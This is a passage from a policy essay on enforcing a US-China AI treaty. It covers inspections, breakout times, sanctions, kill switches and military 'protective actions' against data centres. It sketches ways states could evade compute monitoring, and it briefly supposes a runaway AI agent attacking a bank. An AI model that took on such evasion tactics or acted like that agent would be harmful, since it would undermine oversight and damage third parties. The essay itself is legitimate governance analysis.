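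Yet nobody has ever held a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. Deterrence may be part of the reason, but governments have also had strong suspicions and not requested one. After Syria joined in 2013, the United States and others accused it for years of keeping and using chemical weapons, but they relied on other routes, including a fact-finding mission that began in 2014. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that governments do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator, as Russia backed Syria. An accuser also risks revealing its sources, provoking a request in return, and giving the accused a public victory if the inspectors find nothing.

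Inspections happen far more often when they do not involve a public accusation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency investigates suspicious sites much more often in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that makes such visits politically easier. Under these protocols, the agency's staff can decide to visit without a council vote, usually with 24 hours' notice. Baker finds no known major failure in the system with Additional Protocols, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear facilities. The record is encouraging but limited, because few countries are known to have attempted a serious violation, and the record would not include any that went undetected.

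The obvious way to repair the MIRI draft is to take away the accused country's vote. In a council of two, the accuser would then decide alone, but there is a precedent for this. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, each side could choose which of the other's declared sites to visit at short notice, without giving a reason, up to an annual quota. The quota was 20 for the first three years, then 15 and finally 10. An American visit to a Soviet base was therefore routine and embarrassed neither side.

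Challenge inspections under an AI agreement would also have to cover undeclared sites, which governments are less willing to accept when their own sites could be inspected. In 1984 the United States proposed a chemical weapons treaty with short-notice inspections almost anywhere. After the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American agencies began to worry about their own secrets, and by 1991 the United States was proposing weaker rules.

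### Three, seven or twenty inspections

The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory. The limit would hardly matter as long as the Council must approve inspections by consensus, since the United States and China would rarely approve even one inspection of themselves. If each had the right to inspect the other without the Council's approval, the limit would become one of the most important numbers in the agreement.

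In 1963, Washington demanded seven inspections a year and Khrushchev offered three. Daley describes each number as a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a calculation. Khrushchev also seems to have believed, from earlier conversations with American officials, that two or three would be enough.

If the suspicions are independent and inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit the right site, the formula for random checks gives the chance that they find at least one violation.

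| Inspections a year | One suspicion in 5 is right | One in 10 | One in 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 27% | 7% |
| 7 | 79% | 52% | 16% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 39% |

The last column uses the odds from the lie-detector example for people who fail two independent tests. Twenty inspections are plenty if the intelligence behind them is good, but far too few if it is poor. The quality of the intelligence matters more than the difference between seven inspections and 20. Seven inspections based on suspicions that are right one time in five do almost as well as 20 based on suspicions that are right one time in ten.

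These figures also overstate how well inspections would work. A violator who learned of a request could wipe the drives before inspectors arrived, and a secret project that moved between several small sites might be somewhere else that day. Twenty visits would achieve very little as a random search, since Parshall's estimates of the number needed to find a single hidden cluster ran to more than 100,000 a year.

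It is also odd to set the same annual limit on visits for every country. The limit would be generous for Luxembourg but might be too low for the United States, which has far more chips and laboratories. Because it covers all visits to a territory, whoever requests them, one suspicious government could use up the allowance early in the year. A fairer rule might set each country's limit by its computing capacity and reserve some visits for parties outside the Council.

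### Inspections that start automatically

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that certain anomalies in monitoring data should automatically start an inspection, so that the system would not depend on one government's willingness to accuse another. They do not settle what the triggers should be. One possibility is a persistent gap between the electricity a data centre uses and the work recorded in its logs. The MIRI draft has a weaker version of this idea, in which the Council may consider an inspection because of the technical body's own analysis, even if no party has complained, but must still agree to it.

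Automatic triggers are appealing because both governments would accept the rule before either knew whom it would embarrass, and because American officials would find it easier to admit inspectors to a data centre over a power reading than because Beijing had accused them of lying. For this to work, the agreement would have to exempt the triggers from the Council's veto, or Washington could block the inspections they set off.

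Setting the trigger would be difficult. If the technical body checked each of 5,000 clusters in the United States once a day, it would make about 1.8 million checks a year. Even a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 18 false alarms a year, nearly the whole American allowance of 20 visits. The parties could have each alarm prompt a request for an explanation, with a visit only if the explanation failed. If broken meters or clerical errors explained two-thirds of the false alarms, six would still lead to visits.

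A less sensitive trigger would cause fewer false alarms, but it would also let cheats hide more computing. If an alarm went off only when the records failed to account for 5% of a cluster's chip time, the owner of 1,000 H100s could divert 4% indefinitely. With the chips running at 40% of full speed, that would be enough for a secret run of 5 × 10²² FLOP about every five weeks. The technical body could make this harder by adding up small gaps over several months.

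The Nevada building would not have triggered an automatic inspection, because it was not registered and had no monitored meters. Automatic inspections work well when governments are reluctant to accuse a powerful country over a declared site, but someone still has to report a suspicion about a hidden laboratory.

### How consultation has worked before

Diplomats have handled such suspicions before. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 set up the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met in private at least twice a year to discuss compliance. It settled several complaints in the 1970s. American officials objected that the Soviet Union seemed to be using an air-defence radar in missile tests, and the activity soon stopped. Soviet officials complained that shelters over American missile silos hid the work inside from satellites. The United States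 defended the shelters at first, but made them about half as large in 1977.

A dispute from 1976 is a useful model for a pause. The Soviet Union had to dismantle old missile launchers as it replaced them with launchers on new submarines, and it had fallen behind. It admitted the delay and promised to finish by June. It also accepted an American demand that no more of the new submarines begin sea trials until then, and it kept both promises. The United States could safely wait because the Soviet Union had given up the advantage it would have gained from the delay.

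The Commission did much worse with the huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, which American satellites found under construction in 1983. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that they could not help to defend the interior. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. Soviet officials maintained in the Commission for years that it was for tracking satellites, a use the treaty permitted.

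The Soviet position changed only when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations and new arms agreements. In 1987 he let a group of American congressmen visit the site, and construction stopped soon afterwards. The United States said in 1988 that it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle it, and a month later admitted publicly that it had violated the treaty. The correction had taken six years. A delay that long does little damage when a radar is still under construction, but it would be too long for a trained model, which could do much more damage in that time.

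Consultations under the Biological Weapons Convention ended less well. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping *Thrips palmi*, a crop pest, from a crop-spraying plane that crossed the island in October 1996. The American government replied that the pilot had released smoke to make the plane visible to a nearby airliner. The insect was already present elsewhere in the Caribbean and could have spread to Cuba on its own. The parties met in Geneva in August 1997, and several governments submitted assessments. In December the British chairman reported that the parties could not reach a definite conclusion because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed.

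In 2022 Russia called a meeting, alleging that laboratories in Ukraine were doing military biological work with American support. The United States and Ukraine answered that the laboratories were there to protect public health. The parties met in August and September and reached no consensus. Russia then asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Few governments treated Russia's questions as a neutral request for information, because it had invaded Ukraine six months before the meeting.

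The successful consultations were mostly about fixed objects. Both sides could see a radar or a silo shelter from space, and the radar was just as visible in 1989 as in 1983. The rules were also fairly simple, since observers could tell which way a radar faced without judging Soviet intentions. By contrast, an insect infestation does not show where it came from. Laboratories that study dangerous diseases can look much the same whether they are developing a vaccine or a weapon, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave no one the right to inspect them.

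The long argument over Krasnoyarsk shows that visible evidence was not enough by itself. The accused government also had to want something that it could get only by conceding. The corrections of the 1970s were small and easy to make, and both countries wanted to keep the treaty. Privacy probably helped too, because a government can halve the size of a shelter without announcing that it was wrong. In 1997 and 2022, the accused countries denied that there was anything to correct, and both sides had an audience because they met openly with many other governments.

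The dispute over the California model resembles both kinds of case. If the company had to submit its code and hashes of its data before the run, that evidence is as durable as a radar. Experts can rerun the code in a closed session and see whether it produces the same model. They may still disagree over whether the method counts as new, but they will be examining the same evidence. The Nevada building is closer to the biological cases. By the time anyone inspects it, the engineers may have deleted the files, and a few used chips would fit an innocent explanation equally well.

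### What the US-China incident channel can do

The two governments have nothing like Article XI yet. The closest equivalent is the incident channel they announced in September 2026. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua's account of the same talks mentioned AI but gave no specifics. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts that followed the summit, each of which promises the channel in a single sentence.

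Neither sentence defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. In the next round of official remarks, in November, Bessent said the channel would carry prompt notices about serious incidents involving each country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. He gave no start date or details of how officials would handle the alerts.

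Bessent describes the channel as a way for a country to report trouble with its own models, whereas an objection comes from a country that suspects another. China could still try to send its question about the California model through the channel, but the company would have broken no agreed rule, since the two countries have not agreed to limit research. The United States would have no deadline to reply and no duty to show evidence. If it refused to answer, China would have nowhere to take the complaint.

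Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the channel is not arms control, because it restrains nobody and has no means of verification or enforcement. She compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. That is a fair standard, and by it the channel could be worth having. If a runaway AI agent attacked a Chinese bank by accident, a prompt message saying so might keep the incident from escalating.

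Consultation requires the other side to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. A rule requiring acknowledgement within 36 hours, like the one in the MIRI draft, would be an easy improvement because it commits a government only to replying.

A useful reply about a training method would be harder to arrange. Asia Society argues that in both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models are mostly not the ones with authority. In Washington, the main source of expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with companies through voluntary arrangements and cannot control the release of a model. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. China also has no evaluator with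 clear authority. If Beijing sent its question now, it would be hard to say who in the American government had both the knowledge to answer it and the right to see the company's code.

The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories are a possible exception. Asia Society reports that since 2024 they have tested in a top-secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear weapons. Laboratory staff already know how to examine a private company's model without publishing its secrets, so they could be good candidates for closed technical sessions.

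The channel could also become more like the Standing Consultative Commission. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for encounters between American and Soviet warships on the open ocean, included an annual meeting where naval officers reviewed the year's complaints. The two governments could add a similar meeting to their AI dialogue, with the same technical staff each time. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, which is some reason not to dismiss a modest start. But Asia Society expects the two governments to need at least one to two years just to build a flexible set of technical exchanges and limited confidence-building measures.

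### How an objection could end

If China raised its objection under the MIRI draft, the dispute could end in several ways:

- China accepts the explanation. The company shows in a closed session that its training data included thousands of carefully checked mathematical proofs, and that the approved code reproduces the model.
- The company accepts extra monitoring. The technical body might recommend a resident auditor for a year, or more frequent reruns of the company's work.
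- The company voluntarily suspends the work. It keeps the finished model but stops using the disputed method until the technical body has decided whether to add it to the approved list.
- The parties agree on a new ban. The experts conclude that the method was legal but too dangerous to leave unrestricted. The Director-General could restrict it for thirty days while the Council considered a lasting rule.
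- The Council finds a violation. Inspectors discover that engineers developed a prohibited method in Nevada and hid it in the code, and the Council decides what the United States and the company must do about it.

The second outcome, extra monitoring, is harder to reach than it should be. Article XI lets the Council require it only after finding a violation, so the United States would have to agree that an American company had broken the rules before the Council could impose even this mild remedy. Most real disputes will probably be less clear-cut. The drafters could let the technical body order a few months of extra monitoring, without finding a violation, whenever an explanation was plausible but incomplete. Soviet and American officials settled several disputes in roughly this spirit in the 1970s.

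The dispute could also stall, because a finding of violation needs consensus too. The United States could acknowledge the notice on time, provide an unconvincing clarification on the fifth day and then block every later step. Scher and colleagues hope that their timetable is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before acting on their own, but China would have to decide how long to wait for a ruling that the United States could block.

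## Responding to a violation

Suppose inspectors find a secret laboratory in the Nevada building. An engineer may have rented it privately, the company may have hidden a team there, or the US government may have run the project and lied about it. Each case calls for a different response, but Article XI of the MIRI draft gives the Executive Council the same four options in all three. The Council can require more monitoring or new restrictions, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military force.

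### Who broke the rules

| Violation | Example | Suitable first response |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's offence | An engineer tests a prohibited method on eight rented H100s | Prosecution at home |
| A company's breach | A laboratory disguises a prohibited method in approved code | Fines, a ban on further training, surrender of chips |
| A state's technical breach | A government leaves a small cluster off its register | Correction and extra monitoring |
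| A state's deliberate breakout | A government takes over monitored data centres to train a forbidden model | Immediate shutdown, then sanctions |

Article IX leaves each government to punish its own researchers, with penalties that must be proportionate but severe enough to deter. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They also suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. But many offenders will break the rules by accident, as the university group with the new optimiser might. Long prison sentences would encourage them to hide their results, so the drafters should promise leniency to anyone who reports a discovery promptly.

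The draft sets no minimum penalty, so a country could attract researchers by fining them lightly. American prosecutors might also struggle to punish anyone for publishing code. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) discusses *Bernstein v. United States*, a cryptography case that people often cite to show that the First Amendment protects code. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question is still open. Withdrawing grants is easier. In 2014 the US government paused its funding of gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, without making the research a crime.

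A fine means little to a company that spends billions on chips, so losing the chips would be a better deterrent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests revoking the licences that chips would need to operate, or making chips switch themselves off when they exceed a cap on FLOP. The MIRI draft lets the Council demand the hardware but does not specify who would receive it. This matters because China would gain very little if an American company handed its chips to the US government.

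Governments will make honest mistakes with registers and FLOP estimates, and the agreement should treat these mildly. Article IV obliges a government that discovers an illegal run to stop it and report it, and officials will do this more readily if they expect extra inspections rather than sanctions. If the same government repeatedly makes mistakes that hide chips, the other governments should treat them as deliberate.

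The hardest cases will be when a government blames a company for a project that the government secretly ordered. The other parties could judge the excuse by what the government does next. The excuse becomes more believable if the government prosecutes the managers, hands over the records and lets foreign inspectors question the staff in private.

### Three days or a month

A state that deliberately breaks the agreement may reach the forbidden result before anyone can respond. The time this takes is called its breakout time. American negotiators designed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal to keep Iran about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. A dispute over access to a suspected site could last at most 24 days, which would have left other countries about eleven months to act.

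AI training leaves much less time. Suppose a government starts a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's limit, with its chips running at 40% of full speed. The draft gives the accused government up to five days to explain itself, and up to 24 hours to open the site once the Council calls for an inspection. If the government used all that time, inspectors would enter on day six. A rival with credible evidence could request an inspection without waiting for the explanation, but the Council has no deadline for deciding whether to call one.

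| H100s | Length of the run | If inspectors enter on day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 293 days | 287 days left |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 23 days left |
| 49,000 | 6 days | Just finishing |
| 100,000 | 3 days | Finished 3 days ago |

The table assumes that a rival notices the run as soon as it starts and that the Council agrees to inspect at once. If the rival took a week to notice and the other steps took six days, a violator with about 22,500 chips could finish the run before the inspectors arrived.

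Stopping the model from spreading after that would be very hard. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that nobody can verify that a trained model has been deleted. Training creates saved checkpoints and many copies on different chips, and the best published models take up only about a terabyte. A model that size would fit in the memory of sixteen H100s, the most that anyone may keep unmonitored under the MIRI draft. The other parties could start monitoring the developer's chips, but someone might already have moved a copy elsewhere. Daley argues that detection at this stage provides information but doesn't serve as a warning.

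A pause order has to take effect before the governments argue about it. Either the United States or China can veto the technical body's orders, so the drafters could make each pause binding for thirty days despite a veto. This would stop a company, but a government that had chosen to break out of the agreement would ignore the order.

Stopping a government would require a physical way to shut down its chips. Complete shutdown is reliable only if the operator cooperates. *How to Catch a GPU* treats it as reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one point, but a government could expel the inspectors and turn the power back on. Article VII allows for chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely, but the Council acts by consensus, so the United States would have to agree to disable American chips.

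Scher and colleagues mention two stronger versions that they leave out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. The licences would have to be short, because a government with a month left on its last one could finish the 10²⁵ run on 10,000 H100s, and with 100,000 it would need only three days. Either system would also give each country a way to cripple the other's economy during a crisis over Taiwan, and a hacker who stole the keys could do the same. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which include kill switches, but it seems very unlikely that either government would accept one that its rival controlled.

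Having fewer chips would also lengthen the breakout time. Article VI lets the Council cap annual chip production for this purpose, but for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to take six months, a country could have only about 16,000 H100s in total, far too few to keep today's AI services running in the United States or China. Scher and colleagues estimate that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might raise the breakout time to a decade or more. They chose to retain the chips and factories because they think monitoring can work and want people to keep using existing models.

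Slowing the connections between chips would cost less. In a large training run, groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas groups that only answer users' questions have little to send one another. Article VII lets the technical body restrict these connections, so that a data centre could still run a chatbot but would be very inefficient at training. A government that wanted to break the agreement would have to rewire the building first, and inspectors might notice the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. With 100,000 H100s, the run would take about 290 days instead of three. Better methods of training over slow connections would make the restriction less effective, which is one reason the draft restricts research on such methods.

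Continuous monitoring matters most at the largest sites, where a violator could finish a large run within days. These sites are also the easiest for other countries to find. Notices and challenge inspections are slower and better suited to hidden sites with a thousand chips or fewer, where the same run would take most of a year. They would still be too slow to stop small experiments.

### What Article XII allows

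Under Article XII, any party may take protective actions if there is credible evidence that a state or other group is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The target does not have to be a party. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the party must first try other approaches, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage AI projects through cyberattacks, seize chips, or use military force to destroy hardware.

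Article XII also limits what an attacker may do. The attacker may not take territory, change a government or seize resources, and it must minimise harm to civilians where practical. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement that explains the attack's purpose, identifies the targets and commits the attacker to stop under stated conditions. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or the attacker decides that the threat is over. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a properly limited attack or treat it as aggression.

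The first condition is easier to meet than it appears. Under Article II, the parties must assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. A French company that trained a translation model with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP without permission would therefore count as trying to build superintelligence. Bombing the company would clearly be disproportionate, but a cyberattack might not be.

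Nobody has to approve a protective action in advance. The Executive Council reviews each one and can punish the attacker under Article XI if it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed. But the Council needs consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against its own airstrike or cyberattack. The review would therefore not restrain the two countries best able to attack data centres, though it would restrain less likely attackers such as Brazil. As one remedy, the technical body could publish its own assessment of the evidence, before the attack if time allowed.

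### Whether the threat would deter

Most arms-control treaties leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly because they think a clear threat deters better and because written rules can limit its misuse. They have a point, since a government that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence might attack even if the treaty didn't allow it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make a similar case for deterrence without a treaty. They defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the others through superintelligence. Frontier data centres are vulnerable because they are huge, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. A state would start with mild sabotage and escalate in steps, so that its rival could see the danger and back down. Hendrycks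 and Khoja do not think the threat needs an exact trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state would lose its project whether it gave in to the threat or was attacked. This is a serious problem because, if losing the project is the only punishment, a violator is no worse off for trying, and cheating is worthwhile unless it is certain to be caught. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the violator would also have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and would reveal its hostile intentions. Those are real drawbacks, but they may look small to a government that expects to dominate the world.

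An attack might also fail. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts sabotage with nuclear retaliation, which is very likely to succeed because an enemy cannot intercept it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their strategy depends on stopping a project in advance, not on retaliating. But that makes it even more important for the attack to work, because a failed one leaves the project running and its owners on guard.

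The attacker also has to know when to act, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* centres its criticism on this difficulty. An agreement would help because inspectors would be watching the large data centres, and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is much clearer than the approach of superintelligence.

Delaney estimates the odds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, using China as the attacker. He sees about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would do enough damage to delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these figures imply about a 25% chance that China attacks and the United States backs down, and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not, which could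 mean war between two nuclear powers. Delaney's numbers are personal judgements about a world without a treaty. A treaty might improve the odds, but probably not enough to make bombing data centres an attractive strategy.

An attack on a violator's data centres would also harm civilians. Scher and colleagues chose not to require data centres to be far from cities, partly because they think a violator's chips could probably be shut down without much collateral damage. Recent attacks on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates give some reason to doubt this. Some banks there reported outages afterwards, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Delaney suggests that people who favour deterrence should want data centres in remote places, away from other critical infrastructure. The staff would still be at risk,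 and UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* warns that civilians can lose their legal protection if they take a direct part in hostilities.

### Acting on bad evidence

Iraq is the best-known warning against attacking on poor intelligence. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons, but Iraq repeatedly obstructed them. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, a campaign that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for protective actions. However, the inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let UN inspectors back in until November 2002.

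Western intelligence agencies had to rely more on old information and on defectors during those four years. American officials claimed that Iraq had ordered aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which was back in Iraq by early 2003, concluded that the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets. The United States and Britain invaded that March anyway. Their own investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no revived nuclear programme.

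AI chips are even more ambiguous than Iraq's aluminium tubes, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a legal chatbot. If four out of five suspicions strong enough to justify an attack were correct, which is optimistic given the Iraq case, one attack in five would still destroy a data centre that had complied with the agreement.

Using force can also make later evidence worse, as the 1998 bombing did. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency within weeks, and the agency could no longer verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. The strikes did a lot of damage but left other governments less able to tell what remained. A country that bombed another country's data centre could expect inspectors to lose access to the rest of that country's data centres.

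### The law on striking first

Article XII bases protective actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run may not harm anyone for months, if ever. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. *Anticipatory Military Action on Nuclear Facilities and the Transformation of Article 51* (Kushwaha and Jaiswal, 2026) still calls such strikes very controversial.

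The parties could argue that they had consented to protective actions by signing the agreement. But Article 103 of the Charter gives duties under the Charter, including the duty not to use force, priority over those in any other treaty. Article XII also covers countries outside the agreement, which would not have consented.

Cyber sabotage is easier to defend legally. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* argues that most cyber operations would fall below the legal threshold for a use of force, although other rules would still apply. Stuxnet, the computer worm with which the United States and Israel reportedly destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, is the hardest case to classify. Many people argue that it was a use of force, but no state has officially taken that position. A government that felt compelled to act would probably start with a cyberattack, for both legal and practical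 reasons.

### Punishing a country with a veto

Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when foreign countries bombed them. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site but held back, partly because a war could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. Attacking China or the United States would be far more dangerous.

Peaceful punishment would be difficult too, because both countries have a veto in the UN Security Council and the Executive Council. The injured country would mostly have to act on its own. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2014, failed to change Russian policy, and left the treaty in 2019. A serious dispute over AI between the United States and China would probably end the same way, unless they had agreed in advance on consequences that neither could veto.

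Daley proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as more inspections or a suspension of each side's access to the other's market. He does not say which breach should lead to which consequence, and negotiators would find that the hardest part. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes acting before anyone breaks the rules. Both countries would pause certain kinds of development if agreed warning signs appeared, such as a rapid rise in the share of research that AI systems do by themselves. Neither would have to accuse the other of cheating, but they would still need someone to decide when a warning sign had appeared.

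*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which, if one state committed a violation, the others would stop verifying and complying themselves. This reciprocal suspension needs no vote, and the threat of it is believable because it is easy to carry out. However, it could restart the AI race, which a country confident of winning might welcome.

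Suspending part of an agreement does less damage than suspending all of it. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. The United States responded by withholding data and notifications, but it kept to the limits on warheads and offered to resume sharing if Russia did. Russia had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. In an AI agreement, China could respond to an American violation by refusing to admit American inspectors to some sites, without starting any forbidden training. That would limit the damage, though it might not change American behaviour.

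The 2015 Iran deal prevented a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If a participating country complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. A veto of continued relief would therefore restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China called the move invalid.

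An AI agreement could use the same principle for trade in chips. Permission to trade could lapse every 90 days, when governments update their registers, unless both the United States and China renewed it. Either could then punish the other by doing nothing. But either could also withhold renewal for unrelated reasons, and a government that expected this from the other would have little reason to comply. In 2018 the United States left the Iran deal and restored its own sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year.

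Sanctions also work slowly. The Iran deal's 30 days would be slightly too long to interrupt the 29-day run on 10,000 H100s, and a chip embargo doesn't affect chips a country already has. The threat of sanctions could still discourage a government from planning a violation, especially if it needed a steady supply of foreign chips. For a country that refused to admit any inspectors, AI Frontiers proposes falling back on export controls, pressure on chip suppliers and covert cyberattacks. These could slow the country down but would not reveal what it was doing.

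### Leaving the agreement

A state that wants to build superintelligence might also try to leave legally. Article XV of the MIRI draft lets a party withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it must place all its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. Even after it leaves, the other parties may take protective actions against it. Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for removing equipment in this way.

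North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty explains why they want the rule. The treaty requires only three months' notice and lets a departing country keep its nuclear facilities. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after refusing a special inspection, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In December 2002 it expelled the inspectors. The next month it announced that it would leave the following day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions within a week. Scher points out that many countries have complied with the sanctions, but North Korea has kept its weapons.

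Under Article XV, North Korea would also have had to dismantle its reactor, so it could not have used up its notice period ten years early. But it would probably have refused, and the other countries would have faced the same choice between sanctions and war. The clause is even less realistic for the United States, which would have to dispose of millions of chips under arrangements that China had approved.

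The long notice period could also help a violator. Article XV sets no dates for removing the chips, so a departing country could keep them running for most of the year while it negotiated over where to send them. In twelve months, 10,000 H100s could complete twelve consecutive runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each. The drafters could require the country to switch off its large clusters on the day it gives notice, let inspectors confirm this within 24 hours, and remove the chips on a fixed monthly schedule. If it refused, the other parties would at least know within the first week.
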